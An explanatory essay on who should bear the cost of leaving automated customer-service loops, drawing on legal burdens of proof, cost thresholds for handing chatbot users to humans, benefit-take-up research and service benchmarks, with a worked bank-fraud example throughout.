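# Who bears the burden of exiting an automated loop

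## What an automated loop is and what it costs to leave one

Many organisations put an automated system between the public and their staff. Chatbots answer bank customers, classifiers take down social media posts, and scoring programs decide benefit claims. AI agents carry out tasks, such as booking or paying, while the people they act for do something else. Often the person gets what they wanted and leaves. An automated loop is an interaction in which the system keeps responding, prompting or acting, but the person neither gets what they came for nor gets out.

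Suppose a customer whose card payment is due at midnight finds a $150 charge from a shop she has never used. She tells her bank's chatbot that she did not make the purchase, and it replies with the date, the amount and the name of the shop. She answers that she can see the entry and that it is wrong, and the chatbot repeats the same details. She tries "fraud", then "this is useless", then asks for a person. The chatbot replies that it can help with card transactions and prompts her to specify one. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, calls exchanges like this "doom loops".

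By now she has made at least two exit requests. An exit request is anything a person says or does that shows they want out, even if the system doesn't recognise it. Saying "This is useless" counts, and so does repeatedly pressing zero on a phone menu.

### Four ways out

"Exit" covers four things she might want. She could end the interaction, like someone who says goodbye to a companion chatbot and wants the messages to stop. She could reach a human, which is what she has just asked for. She could have a decision reviewed, for example if the bank turns down her dispute. And she could take back a delegated task. If the bank's assistant pays her bills and the unknown shop is on its list, she will want the assistant to stop before the next payment.

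Getting one of these does not bring the others. Closing the chat window is easy, and it leaves the $150 on her statement.

When someone wants to leave an automated loop by reaching a human, the system has to perform a handoff, which transfers her case to a person with or without its history. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026), a mathematical model of how firms should route service requests, distinguishes a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent passes on the context before leaving, from a "cold" one, in which the next agent gets no context. Customers surveyed for the paper preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait.

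A handoff can also fall between the two. *AgentChangeBench* (2025), a test of how AI agents handle customers who change their goals midway, includes a bank dispute much like the one above. The customer protests that they have already given the transaction details, the filing fails, and the agent transfers the case with a one-sentence summary. The summary mentions a failed dispute and a question about wire transfers but omits the transaction number and the amount, so the customer may well have to supply them again.

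*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a method for turning written policies into programs that check whether AI agents follow them. One such program, for a customer service rule, accepts as a handoff a live transfer, a support ticket that a human specialist will handle, or a notice that a human will contact the customer. It rejects a phone number, an email address or a general support link, all of which leave the customer to start again alone.

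### What getting out costs

The burden of exit is the work and risk of leaving an automated loop. It has four parts, and a designer can assign each to a different party.

Someone has to start the handoff. In the bank case the customer did, and she had to guess at the wording. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) instead proposes an agent that predicts its own failures and offers the handoff before a frustrated user has to keep asking for it.

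A customer who wants to leave may have to give a reason. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on the internal rules of a fictional bank, including one for customers who want to close a credit card. The agent first checks that no dispute or replacement card is pending, that the account is old enough and that the balance is zero. It then asks why the customer wants to leave, logs one of seven reasons and makes a matching offer, such as a year without the annual fee for someone who has been a customer for two years. The agent has to ask for a reason, but any reason will do, because "Other" is one of the seven. If the customer already has a closure reason on file from the past year, the agent skips the offers.

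Leaving a loop also takes the customer's time, including the time she spends typing the transaction number again and again. An hour on hold takes up much more of her evening than an hour's wait for an employee to call back, even though the delay is the same.

Finally, somebody bears the loss while the matter is undecided. If the $150 stays on her bill during the dispute, she has to pay it or pay interest on it. If the bank credits her provisionally, it goes without the money until it finds out what happened. This burden is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the chat window, and it may be the largest of the four for a customer with little money.

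### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two things, and the distinction is useful here. The burden of production is the duty to present some evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence as a whole is closely balanced.

Prakken and Sartor (2009) illustrate the difference with a contract dispute in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. A plaintiff who claims that a contract exists must produce evidence of an offer and an acceptance, then convince the court that both more likely than not happened. If he succeeds, the defendant may reply that she was insane when she accepted. If she offers no evidence of insanity, she loses the point at once. If she offers some, the court will consider it, but she still loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced.

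Some chatbots ask a customer what her problem is and transfer her to a human whatever she answers, which imposes something like a burden of production. Others ask the same question but then judge whether her answer deserves a human, which adds a burden of persuasion. For the first minute, the customer cannot tell which kind she is dealing with.

Prakken and Sartor add a "tactical" burden, which no rule assigns. It is the pressure on whichever side would probably lose if the argument stopped now, and it can shift between the sides any number of times. The bank's chatbot puts a lot of this pressure on the customer. Each time the transaction record reappears, she feels she has to answer it, but her answers don't bring her any closer to exiting the loop, because she has had the burden of persuasion the whole time.

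How much can that burden matter? O'Connor (2005), in *Schaffer v. Weast*, writing for the US Supreme Court, recounts a dispute between a school district and the parents of a boy with learning disabilities over the district's plan for his education. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then put the burden on the district. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. (An appeals court later returned the burden to the parents, as the side seeking relief, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling.)

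O'Connor thought that very few cases would be so evenly balanced. That is plausible for a hearing, where both sides turn up with evidence. But an automated loop can also end because somebody stops, and the result then depends on the default, the outcome that follows when nobody does anything more. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that in court, if nobody introduces evidence, the party with the burden of proof loses. If the bank's customer gives up and goes to bed, one default lets the charge stand without any employee ever hearing of it, while another puts her unanswered request in an employee's queue by morning.

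A dispute also needs a default rule for the period before it is resolved. The statute in the school case has a "stay-put" provision, which keeps a child in the current placement while a hearing is pending. The bank's equivalent is a rule about who holds the $150 during the dispute, which the bank can set separately from the burden of proof.

### The bank case under two designs

A user-justifies design keeps the person in the loop until they justify leaving. A system-justifies design lets the person leave on request unless the system gives an accepted reason to keep them. The bank decides in advance which reasons are accepted, so the chatbot cannot generate new ones.

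| What the customer does | User-justifies design | System-justifies design |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a purchase she did not make | The chatbot shows her the transaction record | The chatbot shows her the transaction record |
| Types "this is useless" | The chatbot detects no request and shows the record again | The chatbot treats this as an exit request and offers her an employee |
| Asks for a person | The chatbot replies that it can help and asks what the problem is | The chatbot explains that it must check her identity, because the employee will see her account, and then starts the handoff |
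| Declines to explain any further | She stays where she is | The handoff goes ahead, with the transaction and her messages attached |
| Stops typing | The chat times out and the charge stands | Her request stays open and an employee contacts her |

The two designs work the same way until the customer asks to leave the loop. If the first reply had solved her problem, she would never have found out which design her bank used. The identity check delays her briefly, which a system-justifies design allows as long as the system gives the reason and lets her leave once she has passed.

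Neither design affects whether the charge is genuine. The employee may investigate and conclude that the customer's teenage son made the purchase. Which design a bank should prefer depends on how much harm each one's mistakes do, and to whom.

The fictional bank in *τ-Knowledge* has a nearly pure user-justifies rule. If the agent can deal with the problem but the customer still wants a human, the agent first tells her it can help and tries to do so. Once she has asked four times, it "may" transfer her, whether or not she has given a good reason.

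Under the rule that Mazza and Levi use, an agent should hand a customer over to a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times, whether or not they ask for a person. Handing over earlier is an error. A turn does not count if it brings new information that changes the situation. In one of their examples, a customer wants a refund for a blender that never came. The agent suggests checking the tracking page, and the customer does so, reports that the parcel shows as delivered and signed for, and asks for the refund again. After a third request, the count is only two, because the tracking information turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery. Under the rule, the agent is right not to hand over yet, which is odd because the customer delayed the handover by following the agent's suggestion.

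Both rules come from benchmarks, so they are evidence of what designers find natural to write down, but we can learn little from them about how common such rules are in real banks.

Even the fictional bank splits the burden between the system and the customer. Its agent has to raise the possibility of a transfer when it cannot resolve a problem, but when it can, the customer must both ask for the transfer and insist on it. Most real systems are also mixed. A bank may let customers ask for a person without giving a reason, then make them wait an hour. A social media platform may let users close an account in two taps but demand a written case from anyone who contests a deleted post. It makes more sense to ask about one kind of exit, and one part of the burden, at a time than to label a whole system.

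### Three hard cases

Suppose the chat window has a large button marked "Talk to a person" that puts the customer in an hour-long queue. She can start her exit with one click and without giving reasons, so in those two respects the design is system-justifies. But she bears all the lost time and any other loss, and if a payment is due at midnight, the wait may cost her a late fee. She is also still in the loop while she waits, since she keeps getting automated messages about her place in line, has no answer, and can't get on with her evening.

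"Nobody is free" might be an accepted reason to hold her on an unusually busy night. But a firm decides how many people to employ, so an hour's queue every night is part of the design. Dada and colleagues treat staffing in their model as one of the firm's choices, along with how far to train the chatbot. The bank could lighten her burden without hiring anyone by calling her back and pausing any time limit on her payment from the moment she clicked.

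Now suppose she immediately reaches an employee who reads the transaction record aloud but has no power to open a dispute, credit her account or pass the case to someone who can. That is enough if she mainly wanted to talk to somebody. If she wanted the $150 looked into, she is still in the loop, because a review must be able to change the decision. The CFPB therefore had reason to mention "highly scripted representatives" alongside chatbots. Such a reviewer should be judged by what he can change. An employee who cannot reverse the charge himself but can send it to a colleague who can does give her a route to a review.

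The most awkward case is a chatbot that ignores her request for a person but resolves her problem correctly. It opens the dispute, credits the $150 and tells her so. The telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for service agents, could lead to this outcome, because the agent should transfer a customer "if and only if" it cannot handle the request itself. An agent might treat asking for a human as a request it cannot handle, but it is also supposed to try its best to resolve the issue before any transfer, which counts against that reading.

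By the definition, the loop is over, since she has what she came for. Under a system-justifies design, though, her exit request should have got her either a transfer or a stated reason. She got neither, so in this respect the design was user-justifies, even though her problem was solved. If she says thanks and closes the window, the request has lapsed. If she asks for a person again, perhaps to find out how the shop got her card number, she still wants something the chatbot has not given her, and another message confirming the $150 credit would put her back in the loop.

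## Deciding which side should carry the burden

Any rule about exits leads to two kinds of mistake. A wrongful hold keeps someone in the loop who should have got out, which happens to the bank's customer each time the chatbot shows her the $150 transaction again. A needless release sends someone out of the loop, usually to a human, when the system would have served them well. An example is putting through a customer who asks for a person but only wants to know when the branch opens. Easier exits mean fewer wrongful holds and more needless releases, so the right default depends on how much harm each mistake does and how often it would happen.

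A designer can make the choice in six steps:

1. Pick one exit and one part of the burden, such as who has to give reasons before a customer reaches a human.
2. Estimate what a human costs and what an error costs, counting everybody's losses.
3. Work out from those costs how likely the system must be to be right before it may keep anyone.
4. Find out how often the system is right about the people who ask to leave, who are not typical of its users.
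5. If it is right less often than step 3 requires, let people go when they ask. If it is right more often, let the system make one more attempt and then let them go.
6. Write down in advance any other reasons for keeping someone.

Only the operator can collect the figures for step 4. If it hasn't done so, it should let people go.

### How sure the system has to be

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold for AI agents that must either act on their own judgment or pass a decision to a human. The same reasoning works for a chatbot that must either keep a customer or hand her over. Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot is right about her case, *h* the cost of having a human handle it, and *e* the cost of an error. A handoff costs *h* whatever happens. Keeping her costs nothing if the chatbot is right and *e* if it is wrong, which averages out at (1 − *p*)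 × *e*. The handoff is therefore cheaper when

*h* < (1 − *p*) × *e*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *h*/*e*.

Suppose sending a customer to a human costs $6 and an error costs $40. Then *h*/*e* is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.85, so the chatbot should keep the customer only if it is at least 85% likely to be right.

The $40 covers everyone's losses. Suppose the bank bears only $8 of it, for a second call and some lost goodwill, while the customer bears the other $32 in late fees and wasted time. A bank that looks only at its own costs will set the threshold at 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. It will keep everyone between 0.25 and 0.85, although handing them over would be cheaper overall.

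| Chance the chatbot is right | Average cost of errors to everyone | Bank's share | Cheaper for everyone (human costs $6) | Cheaper for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $32.00 | $6.40 | Hand over | Hand over |
| 0.5 | $20.00 | $4.00 | Hand over | Keep |
| 0.8 | $8.00 | $1.60 | Hand over | Keep |
| 0.9 | $4.00 | $0.80 | Keep | Keep |

When the chatbot is as likely to be wrong as right, the bank saves $2 by keeping the customer with the chatbot, and she loses $16 on average. A manager who competently follows instructions to cut the cost of each contact will produce this result even if nobody at the bank intends it. Making the bank pay for more of the $40 error raises its threshold slowly, to 0.70 if it bears half and 0.85 if it bears all. If it bears less than $6, it saves money by never handing anyone over.

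The formula assumes the human always gets the case right. If employees are right 95% of the time, a handoff costs $6 plus a 5% chance of a $40 error, or $8 on average, and the threshold drops to 0.80. Employees who can only read the transaction record aloud are no more accurate than the chatbot, so sending customers to them is never worth $6. The bank should let employees open disputes before it spends money making them easier to reach.

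The estimate of *p* also has to be accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises costs. A chatbot that overrates its chances by ten points, treating a true 0.75 as 0.85, will keep customers it should release. A designer can't leave the threshold to the model either, because the language models the two researchers tested had their own thresholds, ranging from 53% to over 100%.

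They also acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain and vary with the context. An average loss of $40 may combine many people who lose $5 with a few who lose hundreds. For a customer who stands to lose $400, the threshold is 0.985, so the chatbot would have to be right 197 times out of 200. It makes sense to set a separate threshold for each type of case or, if the designer cannot tell the cases apart, to base the threshold on the people who would lose most.

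Some exits require almost no resources to grant. Ending a conversation, for example, requires no staff, and as *h* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1. A companion chatbot should therefore let a user leave when he says goodbye, however likely he is to enjoy another message.

### Treating the exit request as evidence

Customers ask for a human more often when a chatbot serves them badly. A request is therefore evidence that something has gone wrong, so the bank should compare its threshold with the chance that the chatbot is right when a customer has asked to leave.

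Suppose the chatbot serves 900 customers out of 1,000 well. Before anyone asks for a human, *p* is 0.9, which is high enough to keep customers with the chatbot. Now suppose that 10% of the well-served customers (90 people) and 60% of the badly served ones (60 people) ask for a human. Among these 150 people, the chance that the chatbot is right is 90/150, or 0.6, so the bank should release them. Releasing them costs $900, while keeping them would cost $2,400 in errors.

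The bank then adds a large button that makes leaving effortless, and half of the well-served customers press it. If the badly served customers still ask at the same rate, 450 requests come from people who didn't need a human and 60 from people who did. The chance that the chatbot is right is now 450/510, or 0.88. A request alone no longer justifies a handoff, because 510 handoffs cost $3,060 and the 60 errors they would prevent still cost $2,400.

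The button might make badly served customers more likely to ask, since forty of them never asked and some of those presumably couldn't find how to reach an employee. If it raises their rate from 60% to 90%, the chance that the chatbot was right about a customer who asks falls to 450/540, or 0.83, and the bank should release everyone who asks after all. With these costs, and a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, a request justifies release if badly served customers are at least 1.6 times as likely to make one as well-served customers. A bank can measure this by putting random samples of the people who ask and the people who don't straight through to employees, who record whether the chatbot had each case right.

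When a request isn't enough by itself, the bank can gather more evidence by letting the chatbot try once more. Suppose only 60% of the badly served customers press the button, and after another attempt 20% of the 450 well-served customers and 90% of the 60 badly served ones ask again. That leaves 90 well-served and 54 badly served customers. The chance that the chatbot is right drops to 0.63, so the bank should let them go. The extra attempt saves 366 handoffs, worth about $2,200, but it wrongly holds six customers, which costs $240, and takes a minute or two of everyone's time.

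Figures that would justify a third or fourth attempt are hard to find. The agent for the fictional bank in *τ-Knowledge* may transfer a customer only after four requests, so the bank is ignoring evidence it had by the second request.

### The case for a system-justifies design

These calculations all need figures that often nobody has, or that only the operator has. The case for a system-justifies design is largely about who should lose when the figures are missing or disputed. It rests on four premises, some of which support more of it than others.

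One reason to put the burden on the operator is that it holds most of the information. The bank can look up how often its chatbot resolves disputes, while the customer sees a single conversation and cannot show that it is typical. She does know some things that the bank does not, above all whether she bought anything from the shop, so it is fair to give her the light burden of production of saying what is wrong. But it isn't fair to keep her in the chat until she has proved that the chatbot can't help, since the bank has the evidence for that.

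The operator also designs the way out of the loop. Somebody at the bank decided whether the word "fraud" would start a handoff to a person. Changing that setting helps every later customer, while a customer who discovers the right word helps only herself. A small firm that buys its chatbot from a vendor has less control over such settings, but the firm, not its customers, chose the vendor.

The operator also has an interest in delay. The bank saves $6 each time a customer gives up, and economists have modelled firms that profit from such hassle. Competition limits the problem where annoyed customers can go elsewhere. People who claim benefits cannot, and an agency with a backlog gets some relief from every abandoned claim, even though it makes no profit. Moynihan, who writes about the burdens governments place on the public, points out that these burdens can keep people out of benefits they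 want and can also trap them in long dealings with punitive parts of the state.

The last premise is autonomy, which applies even when nobody has made a mistake. A customer who wants to pay her own bills again can take the task back from the bank's assistant, even if it has never missed a payment, because the decision is hers. The argument is strongest for ending a conversation or taking back a task, because she is only asking the operator to stop. It is weaker when she wants to reach a human, since she is asking for somebody else's time. It gives little support when she wants a review, because she is asking someone to correct an error and can reasonably be expected to say which decision she means.

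Someone could accept all four premises and still think the bank should often keep people, because the premises establish who has to give the reason but not which reasons are good enough.

### The case for leaving some of the burden on the user

Employees' time is scarce, and a customer who asks for it doesn't pay for it. Suppose that waiting for an employee costs her $3 worth of time and an error would cost her $32. She will want a human whenever the chatbot is less than 91% likely to be right. But a human also costs the bank $6, for a total of $9, and the threshold that counts both sides' costs is about 78%. When the chatbot's chance of being right is between 78% and 91%, she will ask for a human even though that costs more than it saves the two sides combined. Her threshold is therefore also wrong, though by much less than the bank's.

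Needless releases also hurt other customers. After the bank adds its button, employees take 510 calls instead of 150, and a man whose card a thief is using waits behind hundreds of people whose questions the chatbot had already answered correctly.

There is good evidence that congestion deters people from applying for benefits. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. In the areas that lost an office, the average wait at the nearest open one rose by only 4.8 minutes, and offices took 3.4 days longer to process an application. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the resulting fall in applications to congestion, 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. Applications also fell, by 4.6%, in the areas around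 neighbouring offices that stayed open and received the extra visitors.

This is a reason to protect the queue, but a bank can do that and still let every customer reach a human. It can ask each customer whether money is leaving their account right now and put those who say yes at the front.

Fraud is another reason to put some of the burden on users. A thief with a stolen password may try to persuade an employee to change the phone number on the account. If the bank credits every disputed charge immediately, some people will dispute charges they made. The bank therefore needs to check who is asking, and perhaps to limit how much it credits before it investigates. But making customers argue for an exit is a poor defence, because a practised fraudster will probably argue better than an honest customer who is tired and upset.

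### Does hassle screen for need?

A cleverer argument for making people work for an exit is that the work sorts them by need. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, consider a government that wants to help people in need but can't observe who they are. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If applying takes 11 units from each of them, the first still gains 89 and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't. Nichols and Zeckhauser call a requirement that only burdens applicants an "ordeal", and suggest that tedious procedures and demeaning tests may sort applicants this way in real programs. By the same logic, only a customer with a serious problem will sit through a long phone menu.

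Finkelstein (2025) gives a simple test of whether an ordeal is worthwhile in the lecture notes *Redistribution*. Let *s* be the share of applicants with little need, *B* the cost of serving one person, and *u* the value of the service to someone with little need, which is less than *B*. An ordeal with a burden equivalent to *u* is just enough to keep those people away, which saves *s* × *B* per applicant. It also leaves every applicant worse off by *u*, because those who stay away lose the service and the rest bear the burden. The ordeal is better than open access if *s* × *B* is greater than *u*.

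For the bank's button, *s* is 0.88 and *B* is $6. If a well-served customer values a chat with an employee at $1, the test compares $5.29 with $1, and the ordeal passes easily.

The problem with the test is that it assumes an ordeal is equally hard for everyone and that everyone in real need gets through it. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves say that such restrictions must be much harder on impostors than on the people the program is for. An hour's wait might meet that condition if people with less need could earn more in that hour, but a confusing form might be harder on the people the program is for. Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's 1982 model gives the reverse result when applying takes mental effort and the people who most need help find it hardest.

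Deshpande and Li tested which of these happens by studying the agency's closure of 118 field offices between 2000 and 2014. They compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later, so other differences between the areas are unlikely to explain the results. Applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients fell by 16%. If the extra hassle had mostly deterred people with weak claims, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications.

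The drop was steepest, at 34%, among the kind of people whom examiners reject at first but who win on appeal. Among people who never win, it was about 5%. So the hassle most deterred people whose cases needed a second look, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use hassle to ration reviews. It also deterred 14% of applicants who had not finished high school, compared with 5% of college graduates. Using the government's own standard of who deserves benefits, Deshpande and Li estimate that the social costs of the closings were 5.4 times the social benefits. If only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, the closings were a net gain, because very few of those people gave up.

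Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, found something closer to what Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted. They ran a randomised trial with about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but weren't receiving it. A third got a letter saying they probably qualified, a third got the letter and an offer of phone help with the application, and the rest got nothing.

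| | No letter | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |

The program pays less to people with higher incomes, so the falling benefits mean that easier applications brought in people who were less needy. They were still entitled to the money, since officials approved roughly three quarters of applications in all three groups. About 70% of the people who got a letter never called the number on it, and they looked needier than the callers, with more chronic illness and higher medical spending. Making the process easier for those who ask doesn't help people who never ask, and the bank has the same problem with the 40 badly served customers who stay silent.

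Finkelstein and Notowidigdo warn against reading too much into who enrols. Their evidence suggests that people underestimate what they would gain by applying, and that needier people underestimate it more. Someone who stays away for that reason has misjudged the benefit, whereas the theory assumes they judged it correctly and decided it wasn't worth the hassle.

Other studies are similarly divided. Finkelstein describes an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages where making households apply for a cash program, instead of screening them automatically, directed the money to poorer people. Unrath (2024) found that California's regular reporting requirements for food assistance deter better-off recipients more than others. But most of those who drop out are still eligible, and the reports cost so much to administer that he recommends requiring fewer. Naik (2025), in *Mental Health and the Targeting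 of Social Assistance*, estimated that barriers to welfare in the Netherlands burden people with poor mental health 64% more than others, although they need the money twice as much.

The result probably depends on the kind of hassle in automated loops too, but the percentages don't apply, because none of these people were trying to get away from a chatbot. Walking to an application site mostly takes time, while getting out of an automated loop takes persistence, fluency and a good guess at the right words, which is closer to the mental effort that makes the 1982 argument fail.

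Who should carry the burden also depends on how much an error costs. Suppose an ordeal that costs $1 turns away all 450 of the well-served customers who press the bank's button. The bank and its customers together gain about $2,190. If an error costs $40, some of that gain remains even if all 60 badly served customers give up too. If an error costs $400, the gain is gone once six of the 60 give up. A little hassle is therefore defensible for questions about opening hours, but reckless for a claim that someone relies on to pay rent.

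Nichols and Zeckhauser also discuss a gentler way to sort people, by offering help in a form that only the intended recipients want. A bank could do this by sending customers who leave its automated system to an employee who specialises in disputed payments. Someone who wants the opening hours has little use for her, and the customer with the $150 charge reaches her without an ordeal.

### Acceptable reasons for keeping someone

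The operator should list its reasons for keeping people before anyone asks to leave, and each reason must meet four conditions. The system must state the reason as soon as the person asks to leave. The reason must be specific to the case, so "for your security" is too vague, while "the employee will see your account, so I need to check who you are" is good enough. The hold must have a time limit. It must also be reviewable, which means the system logs it and, if the person objects, a human with the power to end it looks at it.

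| Reason | What the system has to state | When the hold ends |
|---|---|---|
| The exit would open an account or private records | Which check it needs and why | When the person passes, or after a few minutes, when she gets another route such as a call to the number on file |
| Stopping now would leave a step half done | Which step, and what would go wrong | When the step finishes or the system can undo it; no new step may start |
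| No human is free | The expected wait, and that demand is unusual | At a stated time, by callback, with any deadlines paused until then |
| This case shows signs of fraud | That a security hold applies, and to what | When an employee decides, within a fixed number of hours |
| One more attempt will probably help | What it is about to try | After one reply |
| The law requires a check or a waiting period | Which rule | When the rule allows |

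Fraud holds and "one more attempt" need extra care. A bank can't tell a suspected thief which signal triggered the hold, so its explanation will always be vaguer than in the other cases, and the employee's quick decision has to make up for that. An operator may make "one more attempt" only if it has measured its system and found it above the threshold for that type of case, and only with people who want a human. Another attempt doesn't help someone who wants to end a conversation or take back a task.

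Some common reasons don't justify keeping a person in an automated loop. A firm may not hold her there until she explains why she wants to leave or hears an offer. It also may not hold her there to protect its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, because that figure counts customers who gave up along with those who got help.

When a time limit runs out, the person gets out of the automated loop even if there was a good reason to keep them in it. Suppose the bank's identity check crashes at 11.40 p.m. and the customer's card payment is due at midnight. An employee cannot yet discuss her account in the chat, but the bank should pause the payment deadline and have an employee call the number on file, both without waiting for her to ask again.

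## Giving customers a way out of a service chatbot

A bank can trap customers in its chatbot without anyone there deciding to. This often starts when whoever runs the chatbot is tempted to target the containment rate, because it is easy to collect and looks like money saved.

The chatbot in the earlier example serves 900 of its 1,000 customers well. Of the 150 customers who ask for a human, it has served 60 badly, and another 40 badly served customers never ask. If the bank puts all 150 through, its containment rate is 85%. If it instead moves the option to the bottom of a help page, where only a third of them find it, whether served well or badly, the containment rate rises to 95%. That helps a manager with a containment target, and the bank saves $600 of its employees' time. But the number of customers who leave with their problem unsolved doubles, from 40 to 80. At $40 each, the extra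 errors cost $1,600, of which the bank bears only $320.

### How customers get stuck

The simplest way a chatbot can leave customers stuck is with a menu that has no option to reach a human. Menus cover the problems their designers expected. BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs customer service for universities and colleges, told Dada and colleagues that it trains chatbots on the most common questions first and adds rarer ones later. That is a sensible use of a training budget, but customers with unusual problems are then the least likely to get help from the chatbot, and so the most likely to need a human. At least one of BlackBeltHelp's clients offered nothing except the chatbot.

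Chatbots also keep people in the conversation by asking them to clarify. One such question is often useful, but a chatbot can keep asking unless its designer sets a limit. A human agent with other customers waiting has a reason to stop and pass on a case she can't solve. A chatbot has virtually no queue, as Dada and colleagues point out, because it can serve almost any number of people at once. Another round of questions costs the bank next to nothing, so the bank has little reason to limit them.

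According to Dada and colleagues, chatbots typically can't make a warm transfer, so a customer who gets through to an employee may have to explain the $150 charge again from the start. If that employee sends her to another department, she may have to explain it a third time.

The CFPB's 2023 report on chatbots in banking found that the ten largest US commercial banks all used them, and estimated that 37% of the US population had dealt with one in 2022. Customers complained that they couldn't get a straight answer or reach a person. The agency also warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction, because a dispute gives the customer rights under federal law.

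The CFPB's report created no new rules. In August 2024 the agency announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a human by pressing a single button, but never issued it. In February 2025, under a new administration, its acting director told staff to stop most of their work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, describes federal efforts on the problem as unsuccessful so far. The CFPB's findings are still a useful record of how these systems fail, though many of the chatbots the agency studied were much simpler than today's.

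### When hassle is profitable

Containment targets can trap people by accident, but *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) explains why a firm might want to trap them on purpose. In the paper's model, a firm divides its customer service into levels. First-level agents can offer only limited compensation, and a customer who wants more has to go through the extra time and annoyance of taking her claim to a manager.

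Suppose a shop has sold faulty $60 headphones to 100 people. A first-level agent can give each of them a $15 voucher, and only a manager can refund the full $60. A customer will go on to the manager if the extra $45 is worth more to her than the hassle. If 60 people decide it isn't, the shop pays out $3,300 instead of $6,000. The arrangement annoys all 100 customers, and some won't come back, but Dukes and Zhu find that it can still be more profitable.

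The levels screen out people with minor complaints and people with invented ones. Keeping out invented claims is a fair aim, but the hassle doesn't fall equally on customers with real complaints. In their plain-language account, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), Dukes and Zhu note that women, African Americans and Latinos may find dealing with customer service more of a hassle. In the model, customers who face more hassle are less likely to take a claim further, so more of the firm's savings would come from them. The same article describes a call centre whose first-level agents could offer only replacements or information about an order. Anyone who insisted on a refund had to ring the company's US headquarters during business hours.

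Dukes and Zhu were writing about human call centres, but their model also fits a chatbot that can only recite transactions well, because the chatbot is a first-level agent that has no power to pay anything and needs no wages. The model can't establish how many firms behave like this. According to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, Dukes and Zhu relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure firms' practices themselves.

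### Why people avoid a chatbot that stands in the way

Keeping customers in a chatbot when they want to leave also makes them less willing to use it again. The consultancy Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) investigated what makes people avoid chatbots. They first asked 400 people to recall a recent customer service episode. Nearly four in five chatbot users had waited less than a minute, but only a quarter to a third of those who dealt with a human had. However, chatbots had resolved only 34–42% of requests, compared with 79–87% for humans. The ranges cover two rounds of the survey. Memories are unreliable, and people may have taken different problems to chatbots than to humans, but the gap is large.

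The researchers then ran experiments in which participants chose between two routes to service. On one, they waited in line for a server who always succeeded. On the other, a chatbot served them immediately but might fail, in which case they had to wait in line and then be served by a human. If the wait and each service stage take 20 seconds and the chatbot succeeds half the time, both routes take 40 seconds on average. If it succeeds three quarters of the time, the chatbot route averages 30 seconds. Participants had to sit through some of their choices, so they had a reason to pick the quicker route.

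When the chatbot route was quicker on average, the share of participants who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if everyone had minimised their waiting time. Most of this reluctance remained when Kagan and colleagues removed the words "chatbot" and "live agent" and made the two routes look the same. Adding the labels back reduced use of the chatbot by at most another 10 points. Some participants disliked not knowing how long they would wait, and some disliked being passed from one stage to another when they knew exactly how long it would take. The researchers call the combination "gatekeeper aversion".

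This is encouraging for designers, because they can change the process without waiting for a better model. In the experiments, people used the chatbot more when the wait after a failure was shorter, and when they could see the average total time for each route. When waits were short, it also helped if the chatbot indicated that it couldn't handle a request instead of always suggesting an answer. From these results, Kagan and colleagues estimate that such changes could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in moderately busy systems. The participants waited only seconds and had no real problem to solve, so the exact figure may not apply to a bank. But a firm that wants people to try its chatbot has a commercial reason to let them leave it quickly.

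### Taking over before the customer is angry

How well a handoff works seems to depend on when it happens. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). For the second half of August 2024, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standardised requests by itself. They took over from it when necessary and handled all other requests themselves. The other 345 workers handled every request without the agent.

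| Type of chat | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week about the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the AI agent (6% of chats) | 15% shorter | No clear change | 0.41 lower |
| Not suitable for it | 2% shorter | No clear change | 0.09 higher |
| All chats | 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

(Wang and colleagues report changes in length as logarithms. The percentages here are converted, so the larger ones differ from those in the paper.)

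The AI agent saved some time without making customers more likely to contact customer service again. Customers whose requests went to it were less happy, while those whose requests went straight to a human were slightly happier, apparently because the workers could give them more attention. The finding on repeat contacts is somewhat sensitive to the method of analysis, since customers in chats suitable for the AI agent came back significantly more often when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day.

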